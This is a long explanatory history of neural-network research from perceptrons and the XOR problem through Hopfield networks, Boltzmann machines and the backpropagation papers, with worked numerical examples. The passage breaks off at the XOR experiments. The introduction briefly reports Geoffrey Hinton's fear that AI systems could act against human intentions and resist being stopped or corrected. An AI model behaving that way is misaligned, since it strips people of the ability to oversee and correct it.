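# Backpropagation and the neural-network research of the 1980s, and what its authors later said about AI risk

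## Neural networks before 1982 and the problem of hidden units

Backpropagation is a method for training artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple computing elements joined by adjustable connections. A small group of psychologists, physicists and computer scientists worked out this and several related methods in the 1980s. Developers still use backpropagation to train large language models, the very large networks behind products such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next piece of text. Some of these researchers now warn about the consequences of their work. Geoffrey Hinton, the best known of them, fears a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Others from the same circle, notably Yann LeCun, think this fear is misplaced.

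The methods of the 1980s solved a problem that was by then about twenty years old. Researchers around 1960 could train a network whose inputs fed straight into its outputs. They knew that such networks were too weak for many tasks and that adding hidden units between the inputs and outputs would make them stronger, but they had no reliable way to train the hidden units.

### Units, weights and error

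A unit, or artificial neuron, receives numbers along its connections, multiplies each by that connection's weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weight is the strength of the connection and can be positive or negative. Training changes the weights. Many early units put out 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not.

Training also requires a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, called the error or loss. A common measure is the sum, over all examples, of the squared difference between the desired and actual output.

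Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and no threshold, so that its output is just w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second. The task is logical OR: the output should be 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 in the other three cases. With both weights at 0 the unit puts out 0 every time, misses three of the four targets by 1, and has an error of 3. At that point a small increase in either weight lowers the error at a rate of 4 per unit of weight. Gradient descent means changing each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to that slope. With a step of one tenth of the slope, both weights move to 0.4 and the error drops to 0.76. The slope is now 1.6, so the next step takes the weights to 0.56 and the error to about 0.40; a third step gives 0.624 and 0.34. The steps shrink as the ground flattens, and the weights settle at two thirds, with an error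 of one third. (The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, which uses the same example, prints 0.75 as the resting point, but the error there is 0.375 and still falling.)

The remaining error of one third comes from the unit itself, because no pair of weights can give 1 for each input alone and also 1 for both together. A threshold of one half, applied to the final sums, would still classify all four cases correctly.

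Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford published this kind of training in 1960. Their rule, often called the delta rule, changes each weight by the product of a small constant, the difference between target and output, and the input on that connection. For a single layer of such units, the error surface is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the best weights. Networks with more layers can have local minima, which are weight settings that no small change improves even though a better setting exists elsewhere.

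### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had meanwhile built a machine out of threshold units. His Mark I Perceptron had a "retina" of 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 square, 512 association units, and 8 response units that gave the answer. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 photocells. As Liu stresses in an essay on the history of backpropagation, Rosenblatt wired these connections at random and then kept them fixed. Only the weights from the association units to the response units changed with training.

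The learning rule changes nothing when the machine responds correctly to a pattern. If a response unit came on when it should have stayed off, the rule raises its threshold by 1 and lowers the weight from every active input by 1. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, the rule does the reverse. Weights from inactive inputs stay the same because they cannot have contributed to the mistake. On the OR task, starting with both weights and the threshold at 0 and going through the four cases in turn, the rule makes four corrections and arrives at weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0, after which the machine makes no more mistakes.

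Rosenblatt's convergence theorem states that, in general, if some setting of the weights and threshold classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem does not show that such a setting exists, or that the rule will find it quickly. Minsky and Papert (1969) pointed out in *Perceptrons* that a machine with a finite number of settings could find the right one by trying them all, so the theorem is useful only if the rule is much faster than that. They found that for some geometric tasks, the training time grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

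### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the smallest task that a single threshold unit cannot perform with any setting of its weights and threshold. The output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four possible input pairs puts a condition on the weights and the threshold θ.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Desired output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
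| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle rows gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first row makes θ positive, so w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. But w₁ + w₂ must be less than θ by the last row. No values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy all four conditions, so no learning rule could find them.

The four cases can also be drawn as the corners of a square. A threshold unit draws a straight line across the square and outputs 1 on one side of it. For OR, a line can cut off the corner where both inputs are 0. For XOR, the two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite each other, so no single line can separate them from the other two. Tasks that a line can solve (or a plane, with more inputs) are called linearly separable. Of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, only XOR and its negation are not linearly separable, but the engineer J. K. Hawkins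 noted in a 1961 review that the share of functions a single layer can compute shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

A network can compute XOR with one hidden unit. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows a network in which both inputs connect to the output unit and to a hidden unit, all with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5. The output unit therefore turns on when one input is on, because it receives 1, but stays off when both are on, because it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

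A hidden unit sits between a network's inputs and its outputs. It adds what Rumelhart and colleagues called an internal representation. A network without hidden units tends to give similar answers to similar inputs, but XOR requires the same answer for patterns that have nothing in common. With enough hidden units, a network can recode its inputs to make any desired mapping possible. People already knew this in the early 1960s.

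### No target for the hidden unit

A person who already understood the problem chose the weights in that small network. Rosenblatt's rule could not have found them, because it compares a unit's output with the desired output, and the task specifies a desired output for the output unit but not for the hidden unit.

Suppose the network wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on. The hidden unit may have failed to come on, or it may have come on but have too weak a connection to the output, or the direct connections may be too strong. Working out how much each weight contributed to the error is the problem of credit assignment. Threshold units make this harder, because a small change to a weight leading into a hidden unit usually leaves the unit's summed input on the same side of the threshold. The output then does not change, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

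The groups working on neural networks knew that they lacked a general method for training the intermediate layers. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, collected their writings and interviewed those who were still alive. In 1961, Hawkins used XOR as his example and reported that no general criterion existed for teaching these layers. Rosenblatt tried a heuristic that passed errors backwards. Widrow had a procedure for two layers that worked in some small experiments but came with no guarantee, and he told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule was known for training all the weights of a layered machine, and his colleague Charles Rosen remembered that "everybody was aware of that problem".

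Most of these researchers then left the field. Widrow applied his single-layer rule to antennas and telephone lines, where it worked very well, and adaptive filters based on it went into ordinary modems. The SRI group hired a student of Marvin Minsky's to teach them the programming language LISP and built a mobile robot, Shakey. This happened around 1965 and 1966, about three years before Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for the field's decline.

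### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. They wanted to know why the performance of perceptrons was good on very simple problems but fell off quickly on harder ones.

Their perceptron has two stages. First, a set of detectors each compute a yes-or-no fact about the picture on the retina. Then a single threshold unit combines the weighted answers. If a detector could depend on the whole picture, the scheme would be trivial, because one detector could do the entire job. So they restricted each detector to either a limited number of points (the maximum is the "order" of the perceptron) or points within a small circle. They then asked which properties of a picture the perceptron could still compute.

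A perceptron can tell whether a figure is convex using detectors that each examine at most three points (order 3), because convexity depends only on triples of points. To compute parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, it needs at least one detector that covers every point of the retina. To tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more points as the retina grows, many hundreds each on a 100-by-100 grid. A perceptron whose detectors are confined to small circles cannot test for connectedness.

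The proof of that last result uses a figure that is in two separate pieces and is much longer than any detector's circle. The figure is drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. For the original figure, the weighted sum must fall below the threshold. Changing the left end affects only the detectors near that end, and it must raise the sum above the threshold. Changing the right end must do the same through other detectors. When both ends are changed, both amounts are added, so the sum is higher still and the perceptron wrongly outputs "connected". This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

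These theorems concern what one trainable layer can compute from local detectors, whatever the learning rule. They do not cover networks with several trainable layers, which the book discusses only briefly. Minsky and Papert mention "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and call confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They add that someone may find a powerful convergence theorem for the multilayer machine, or a deep reason why none has been found. The later textbook chapter's claim that they believed no general procedure could be found slightly overstates this conjecture.

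Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert in 1970. He wrote that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so parity was a strange test for a model of human perception. He also complained that they had treated the simple perceptron as the final version when it was only a first step. He was right about the second point, but he had no training method.

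### Symbolic AI and the 1970s

Symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules of inference, prospered instead. The robot Shakey, for example, used an internal model of the blocks in its room to plan before it moved. Connectionism, the rival view, holds that thought arises from many simple connected units that learn. Symbolic AI suited the digital computers of the day and was better funded. A former official of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled grants of 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, at a time when the Pentagon's research agency ARPA could give symbolic AI hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

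In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the usual history as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep "Lord DARPA's research funds" (DARPA is ARPA's later name). The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* still teach a plainer version, in which the book "nearly killed" neural-network research. Minsky once boasted that it had put a stop to the papers on perceptrons.

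Neural-network research was already in decline when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks, and Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants well before then. Olazaran argues that the book mattered because the opponents of neural networks, who won the debate, took it as a case against neural networks in general, which its theorems did not support. That seems right but incomplete, since his interviews also show a simpler cause of the decline, which is that nobody could train the hidden units.

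Research continued afterwards. Hinton worked on neural networks during the 1970s, as did Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, David Willshaw and Igor Aleksander in Britain, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun'ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Leon Cooper in the United States. They studied memories that recall a whole pattern from part of it, networks that organise themselves without a teacher, and how nerve fibres form orderly maps in the brain. The work had moved towards neuroscience and psychology and away from the big AI laboratories, and it was stronger in Europe than in America.

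By the early 1980s companies were selling expert systems, symbolic AI programs that applied a store of specialist knowledge by rule, but symbolic AI was having much less success with speech, pattern recognition and common sense. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gave connectionists an argument based on the speed of the brain. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet a person can perform a complex act such as recognising a face in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do it in fewer than about a hundred sequential steps, while the AI programs of the time needed millions. The argument favours massive parallelism but does not show how to train a parallel machine.

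### The San Diego group

Most of the people who brought neural networks back into AI and cognitive science were psychologists. David Rumelhart and James McClelland led a research group on parallel distributed processing, or PDP, centred on the University of California, San Diego. Hinton belonged to the group and was at Carnegie-Mellon University by 1985, while Ronald Williams worked with Rumelhart in San Diego. The Office of Naval Research, which had earlier funded the perceptron, also supported some of their work. "Distributed" refers to distributed representation, in which each thing has its own pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many things. The group set out its programme in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in 1986, with models of how people recognise words and how children learn the past tense of verbs.

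Researchers still lacked a rule for training hidden units, and Rumelhart and colleagues described three responses to this problem. One was to let hidden units organise themselves without a teacher, but this did not guarantee a result that suited the task. Another was to design the internal representation by hand. The third was to look for a procedure that would learn a suitable representation from the task itself. The group's first success with this approach, the Boltzmann machine, drew on statistical physics.

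## Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines, 1982–1985

The Boltzmann machine grew out of a model of memory by John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into molecular biology. An invitation to a neuroscience meeting got him interested in networks of neurons, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). In 1980 he left Princeton for a chair in chemistry and biology at the California Institute of Technology, where he could experiment freely on computers.

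The atoms in a magnetic material, each a tiny magnet, can act on one another until whole regions point the same way. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether many simple neurons might likewise compute something useful without anyone designing the circuit. He had in mind a memory that could recall a whole item from part of it. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory would return the full reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and an ideal one would do so even with the misspelling "Vannier".

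### The energy function

In a Hopfield network every unit can connect to every other, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. The network has no layers. Each unit i has a value s_i of +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but noted that the ±1 version stores twice as much at the same accuracy.) To update, unit i adds up its weighted inputs, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, where w_ij is the weight between units i and j. It becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero. The units update one at a time, in random order.

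The energy function assigns a number to every state of the whole network:

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j

The factor of one half corrects for the double sum, which counts each pair of units twice. A pair with a positive weight lowers E if its two units have the same value, and a pair with a negative weight lowers E if they differ. A low energy therefore means the units' values fit the weights well.

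Updating one unit never raises E. When unit i flips, only the terms that contain s_i change. Because the weights are symmetric, these terms add up to −s_i h_i before the flip. The flip reverses their sign, so E changes by 2 s_i h_i, where s_i is the value before the flip. The unit flips only if s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so this change is negative. Since every flip lowers E and the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach a local minimum of the energy, a state in which no single flip would lower E. The weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in training, where a local minimum is a setting of the weights.

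Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that the proof needs both symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates. If all units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. Hopfield also simulated 30-unit networks with random asymmetric weights. Most still settled, though a few cycled or wandered among states close to one another.

### Storing a pattern

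A Hopfield network can store one pattern by setting each weight w_ij to s_i s_j, the product of the values of the two units it connects. The weight is positive if the two units have the same value in the pattern and negative if they differ. This rule resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together.

If a three-unit network stores the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the weight between units 1 and 2 is −1, between 1 and 3 it is +1, and between 2 and 3 it is −1. Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), in which the middle unit is wrong. The three pairs contribute −1, +1 and −1 to the sum, which is therefore −1, so E = +1. The middle unit receives −1 from each neighbour, a total of −2, so it flips to −1. Each pair now contributes +1, and E = −3. The outer units each receive +2 and stay at +1,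 so the network has recovered the stored pattern and stops.

In the starting state, the inputs to each outer unit cancel to zero, so the convention for ties matters. If a unit with zero input could flip, the network might end in (−1, +1, −1), which is the stored pattern with every sign reversed. This state also has energy −3, because the formula contains only products of pairs, which stay the same when both signs change.

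To store several patterns, Hopfield added up the weights that each would need on its own. Every weight then reflects all the patterns, and when the network recalls one, the others act as noise. With 100 units and 5 random patterns, almost every pattern was stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled with fewer than 5 units wrong, while the rest drifted to quite different states. With 500, none was stable. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for N units.

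He also tested recall from damaged patterns, using 30 units and 5 stored patterns. With up to 5 units changed, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90 per cent of the time, but with 12 changed it did so about 20 per cent of the time. When he started the network from random states, about 10 per cent of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Some such states are blends of stored patterns. Dehghani shows that a majority vote among three stored patterns can be an energy minimum.

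Researchers were already working on memories of this kind in the 1970s, when William Little also studied lasting states in networks with loops. Hopfield's energy function let researchers prove, without following every unit, that recall would settle. His network did not address the problem of hidden units. Every unit was part of the pattern, so its correct value was known and a formula could supply the weights.

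### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, wanted to use Hopfield networks for perception instead of memory. In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) explains the idea with a line drawing of a solid object. Each line could depict many different edges in space, because the drawing doesn't show the depth of the line's ends. Visible units represent the lines, and hidden units represent the possible edges. Negative weights connect the units for edges that a viewer could not see at the same time. Positive weights connect the units for edges that join, and these weights are stronger if the edges meet at a right angle. A low-energy state of the network is then a sensible interpretation of the drawing.

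This use raised two difficulties. The first was that a network used as a memory should settle into the nearest energy minimum, but in a network used for interpretation the nearest minimum may be a poor one, and a network that can only lower its energy cannot leave it. The second was finding the weights, including those of the hidden units.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, dealt with the first difficulty by making the units random. A unit is on (1) or off (0), and ΔE is the amount by which turning it on would lower the energy, which equals its total input minus its threshold. The unit turns on with probability

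p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where T is a number that acts like a temperature. If ΔE is 2, the unit turns on with probability 0.88 at T = 1. At T = 4 the probability is only 0.62, and at T = 0.25 it is almost 1. A hot network often moves uphill and so escapes from poor minima, while a cold one behaves much like Hopfield's. The usual procedure is to start hot and cool gradually, as a metalworker anneals steel, so that the network finds a broadly good region before it settles the details.

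After enough updates at a fixed temperature T, the network reaches thermal equilibrium. Its units keep changing, but the probability of each overall state stays constant. These probabilities follow the Boltzmann distribution, named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, in which a state of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T).

### Learning from two sets of measurements

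Training should make the network, when it runs freely, produce patterns on its visible units as often as they occur in the data. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch by

G = Σ P(V) ln [P(V) / P′(V)]

where P(V) is the probability of a visible pattern V in the data and P′(V) is its probability in the freely running network. G is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise, so it plays the part of the error. Its slope with respect to any weight turns out to be very simple, which gives the learning rule

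Δw_ij = ε (p_ij − p′_ij)

Here p_ij is how often units i and j are on together while the data fix the visible units, p′_ij is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε is a small constant. Both frequencies must be measured at equilibrium. If two units are on together 30 per cent of the time with data and 20 per cent without, the weight between them rises by a tenth of ε. Hinton calls the two conditions wake and sleep. Wake lowers the energy of states that go with real data, and sleep raises the energy of states the network produces by itself.

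The rule needs no target for a hidden unit. How often two connected units are on together already reflects the effect of all the other weights, so the change in each weight depends only on the two units it connects. Gradient descent also works with these random units, unlike with threshold units, because a small change in a weight always changes some probabilities slightly. Ackley and colleagues presented the rule as a solution to the credit-assignment problem, which they blamed for the demise of perceptrons. They did not promise that it would find the best weights, since G can have local minima when there are hidden units.

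### The encoder experiment

Ackley and colleagues tested the rule on a task whose best solution they knew. The network had two groups of four visible units, connected only through two hidden units. In each of the four examples, one unit in the first group was on, along with the corresponding unit in the second. Two hidden units have four possible on/off combinations, so a perfect solution had to use a different one for each example. All weights started at zero, and the researchers did not specify which combination should represent which example.

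The network found a perfect code in all 250 tests. The median time was 110 learning cycles and the longest was 1,810. At first the network developed negative weights within each group, so usually only one unit in a group came on at a time. The hidden units then began to form codes, but two examples often shared the same one. Visible units that shared a code came on together more often when the network ran freely than they did in the data, so the learning rule lowered the weight between them and made their codes diverge. Resolving these conflicts was the longest stage of learning.

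Larger versions were harder. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, the network found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles, and seven codes in the other four. The median time to find all eight was 1,570 cycles. A network with 40 units in each group and ten hidden units, almost twice the minimum, ended up 98.6 per cent correct, and the spare hidden units clearly helped. The experiment showed that a network could learn its own internal representation from examples, although the examples were artificial and the networks tiny.

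Learning was slow because the network had to reach equilibrium before every measurement, both with the data and without. In the smallest encoder, each learning cycle required 16 separate coolings, each followed by a period of counting. Over a median run, a hidden unit got roughly 35,000 chances to change its state. The rule also depends on the difference between two estimated frequencies, and estimating a small difference takes many samples. Hinton explained in his Nobel lecture that learning gets slower as it proceeds, because large weights slow the approach to equilibrium (*Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, 2024). Ackley and colleagues called the algorithm "very slow". Their computer slowed it further because it had to simulate a parallel network one step at a time.

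### Why physicists took an interest

Physicists already knew Hopfield's energy function from the Ising model of magnetism. Each atom in that model is a small magnet that points up or down, and a coupling between two atoms makes them tend to point the same way or opposite ways. The atoms correspond to units in Hopfield's network, and the couplings correspond to weights. In a material called a spin glass, the couplings are a random mixture of both kinds. No arrangement can satisfy them all, and the material has a great many stable states. Having so many makes the lowest-energy state hard to find, but it is useful in a memory.

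In the mid-1980s, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the storage limit that Hopfield had estimated by simulation, using mathematics that physicists had developed for spin glasses in the 1970s. For random patterns in a very large network of N units, they found a limit of about 0.138N patterns. A simpler calculation, which treats the other patterns as independent noise, misses this figure because it leaves out the extra noise created when a few wrong units disturb others. Above the limit, recall breaks down abruptly, much like a phase transition in a material.

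The Princeton physicist William Bialek said in *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (Physics Today) that Hopfield's work was about "introducing a whole point of view that just didn't exist before". Neuroscientists were slower to adopt it. According to *Emergence* (2025), Sompolinsky wrote in 1989 that the work had a marginal impact on neuroscience, though he later led neuroscience groups and shared the Brain Prize.

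### What the 2024 Nobel Prize cited

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Academy's press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credits Hopfield for his associative memory and Hinton for the Boltzmann machine. Neither the release nor the Academy's popular account mentions backpropagation, although Hinton is better known for it and people often assume it won him the prize.

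The Nobel Committee for Physics gave the fullest account of the grounds for the prize in *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*. In the introduction, the committee compares neural networks with models of magnetism and says that the prize recognises research exploiting this connection. The document then describes Hopfield's network, his later version with continuous values, the Boltzmann machine and Hinton's work on deep networks in the 2000s. It has one main paragraph on backpropagation, in which the committee calls the 1986 work of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "a key advance". The committee adds that the three reinvented a scheme others had already applied to related problems, and that their more important contribution was to show what networks with hidden units could learn. Some people later complained about whom the prize left out.

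So backpropagation was a supporting part of the committee's case. This makes sense for a physics prize, because the method comes from calculus and owes nothing in particular to physics. The philosopher Peter Ludlow writes in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* that much of the talk after the announcement was about whether AI belongs to physics at all. He did not object to the prize on those grounds. It is harder to say whether the two models "enable" today's machine learning, given that the committee itself said the original Boltzmann machine was of limited practical use. The answer depends on what Hinton did with a simplified version twenty years later.

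### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units and one layer of hidden units, with no connections inside either layer. When the visible units are fixed to the data, the hidden units cannot influence one another, so updating them all once, simultaneously, brings them to equilibrium. When the visible units are not fixed, reaching equilibrium still takes many steps. In 2002 Hinton published a faster method, contrastive divergence, which updates the hidden units from the data, then the visible units from the hidden ones to get a "reconstruction", and then the hidden units once more. The learning rule compares how often two units are both on given the data with how often they are both on given the reconstruction. This only approximates the original rule, but it works well in practice and is far faster.

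One hidden layer cannot build up features in stages, such as from edges to shapes to objects. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train several layers one at a time. They trained one restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, used the states of its hidden units as data for a second machine, and so on. The resulting weights were the starting point for an ordinary layered network, and backpropagation then adjusted all the layers together. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used a similar method the same year to compress data. Many researchers had come to think that deep, densely connected networks were impossible to train. Starting from these weights, such networks learned much faster, and they needed fewer labelled examples because the first stage used no labels.

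In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used the method to beat existing systems at recognising fragments of speech sounds. By 2012 Google had equipped Android phones with a speech recogniser whose training began with stacked restricted Boltzmann machines. Researchers meanwhile found simpler ways to choose the starting weights, and most stopped using the stacks. Hinton compares the stacks to an enzyme, which helps a reaction along and is not needed afterwards. Backpropagation, which had made only the final adjustments in these systems, now did all the training.

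## The backpropagation papers of 1985 and 1986

The Boltzmann machine could train hidden units, but only slowly, and it needed random units and equal weights in both directions. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented a method without these requirements in their San Diego report of September 1985, which became chapter 8 of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a four-page letter published in *Nature* on 9 October 1986, described the same method and added a larger demonstration. Others had independently found versions of the method, some much earlier.

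The Office of Naval Research supported the work through a contract with its Personnel and Training Research Programs and put no limit on the report's distribution. The private System Development Foundation also gave grants.

### From the inputs to the error

In its simplest form the network has a layer of input units at the bottom, a layer of output units at the top and any number of hidden layers between them. Connections run only upwards, though they may skip a layer. Each unit j adds up its weighted inputs,

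x_j = Σ_i w_ij y_i

where y_i is the output of a lower unit i and w_ij is the weight on the connection from i to j. It then puts the total through the logistic function,

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

which gives a number between 0 and 1. In a Boltzmann machine at T = 1 the same formula gives the probability that a unit turns on. Here the unit passes on the number itself, so nothing is random. A unit can also have a bias, which is a weight from an imaginary unit that is always on. It works like a threshold with the opposite sign, and training changes it in the same way as any other weight.

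Working out the layers in order from bottom to top is called the forward pass. At the end of it, each output y_j can be compared with the desired output d_j. The error for one example is

E = ½ Σ_j (y_j − d_j)²

and the total error is the sum over all the examples. The factor of one half is there only to make the slopes simpler.

### From the error back to the weights

Gradient descent requires the slope of the error with respect to every weight. The chain rule of calculus gives these slopes, because rates of change multiply along a chain of effects. If B changes three times as fast as A, and C changes twice as fast as B, then C changes six times as fast as A.

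For an output unit the chain is short. Its total input affects its output, and its output affects the error. Multiplying the two rates gives

δ_j = (y_j − d_j) × y_j (1 − y_j)

The first factor is the slope of the error with respect to the output, and the second is the slope of the logistic function. The product δ_j is the unit's error signal, which measures how fast the error changes as the unit's total input changes. (In the 1985 report it has the opposite sign.)

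A hidden unit has no desired output, but it can affect the error only through the units it feeds. If the output of hidden unit i rises slightly, the total input of a unit j above it rises by w_ij times as much, and so the error changes at the rate w_ij δ_j. Adding up these effects over all the units that i feeds, and multiplying by the slope of unit i's own logistic function, gives

δ_i = y_i (1 − y_i) × Σ_j w_ij δ_j

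A hidden unit's error signal is a weighted sum of the error signals of the units above it, so the task does not have to specify what the hidden unit should do. Rosenblatt and Widrow had lacked this step. The calculation starts at the outputs and works down one layer at a time, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

The slope for a single weight is then

∂E/∂w_ij = δ_j y_i

or the error signal at the upper end of the connection times the output at the lower end. Gradient descent changes the weight by −ε times this slope, where ε is a small constant called the step size or learning rate. Rumelhart and colleagues called the method the "generalized delta rule", because for a single layer of linear units it reduces to Widrow and Hoff's rule of 1960.

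The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies once for each connection to find the units' total inputs. In the backward pass, it multiplies once for each connection to pass the error signals back, and once more to get the slope for that weight. The work in both passes grows in proportion to the number of connections. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from a single backward pass, whereas the obvious alternative, changing each weight slightly in turn and running the network again to see how the error changes, needs an extra forward pass for every weight. The family-tree network described below has 576 connections, so that method would need 576 extra forward passes for each example.

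### One update by hand

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. Suppose it has no biases, the input is 1, the lower weight is 0.5, the upper weight is 1.0 and the target is 1.

The hidden unit receives 0.5 and puts out 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.6225. The output unit receives 1.0 × 0.6225 and puts out 0.6508. This is 0.3492 below the target, so the error is half the square of 0.3492, or 0.0610.

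The error signal of the output unit is −0.3492 × 0.6508 × 0.3492 = −0.0794. It is negative because more input to this unit would lower the error. Multiplying the signal by the hidden unit's output gives the slope for the upper weight, −0.0794 × 0.6225 = −0.0494.

The hidden unit's error signal is −0.0794 times the upper weight, 1.0, times the slope of the hidden unit's logistic function, 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.2350, which gives −0.0187. Since the input is 1, this is also the slope for the lower weight. With a step size of 1, each weight rises by the size of its slope.

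| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | 0.5000 | 0.5187 |
| Upper weight | 1.0000 | 1.0494 |
| Hidden unit's output | 0.6225 | 0.6268 |
| Network's output | 0.6508 | 0.6588 |
| Error | 0.0610 | 0.0582 |

This result lets us check the slopes. Changing each weight should lower the error by its slope times the change, which comes to 0.0494² + 0.0187² = 0.00279 for the two weights together. The error falls by 0.00276, slightly less because the slopes change as the weights move.

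### Smooth units, random weights and momentum

The derivation works only if every unit has a usable slope, which threshold units lack. Purely linear units have a slope, but several layers of them can compute only what one layer can. The units therefore have to be smooth and nonlinear. The logistic function is one of many that meet both conditions.

The logistic function can also slow learning, because its slope, y (1 − y), is largest when the output y is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this helped to keep learning stable, because weights change most in units whose outputs are not yet close to 0 or 1. But a unit's output can also be close to the wrong value. If the target is 1, an output unit at 0.5 has an error signal of −0.125, while a unit at 0.01, which is much further from the target, has a signal of only about −0.01. The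 textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* recommends another error measure, cross-entropy, which makes the output unit's signal y − d, the output minus the target, though hidden units can still get stuck when their outputs are near 0 or 1.

Outputs of exactly 0 or 1 would require infinitely large weights, so the researchers usually set the targets at 0.1 and 0.9 in the 1985 experiments.

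The initial weights have to be random. If two hidden units have the same connections and start with the same weights, they give the same output and receive the same error signal, so their weights change by the same amount. They stay identical throughout training and do no more than a single unit could. Small random weights, for example between −0.3 and 0.3, prevent this.

Rumelhart and colleagues also changed plain gradient descent to make it faster. Each new weight change included a fraction α of the previous one:

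Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1)

They called this momentum and usually set α at about 0.9. It helps when the error surface has a long ravine with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Steps big enough to make progress along the floor tend to bounce between the sides. With momentum, the sideways movements keep changing sign and largely cancel, while the movements along the floor add up. On a steady slope with α = 0.9, the steps grow to ten times their original size.

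Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, compared learning with momentum to a ball bearing rolling down the error surface through a thick liquid. They found that momentum should start low. In one task, a network learned to associate 20 pairs of random patterns after 107 sweeps through the examples, with momentum set to 0.5 for the early sweeps and 0.95 later. When they started with momentum at 0.9, the weights overshot, and the error was rising by the third sweep.

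### XOR and parity

Most of the experiments in the 1985 report used small problems with known answers, so the researchers could see what the hidden units had learned. They started with XOR, training networks on it hundreds of times. The network in the run they printed had one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. With a step size of 0.5, it reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four cases.

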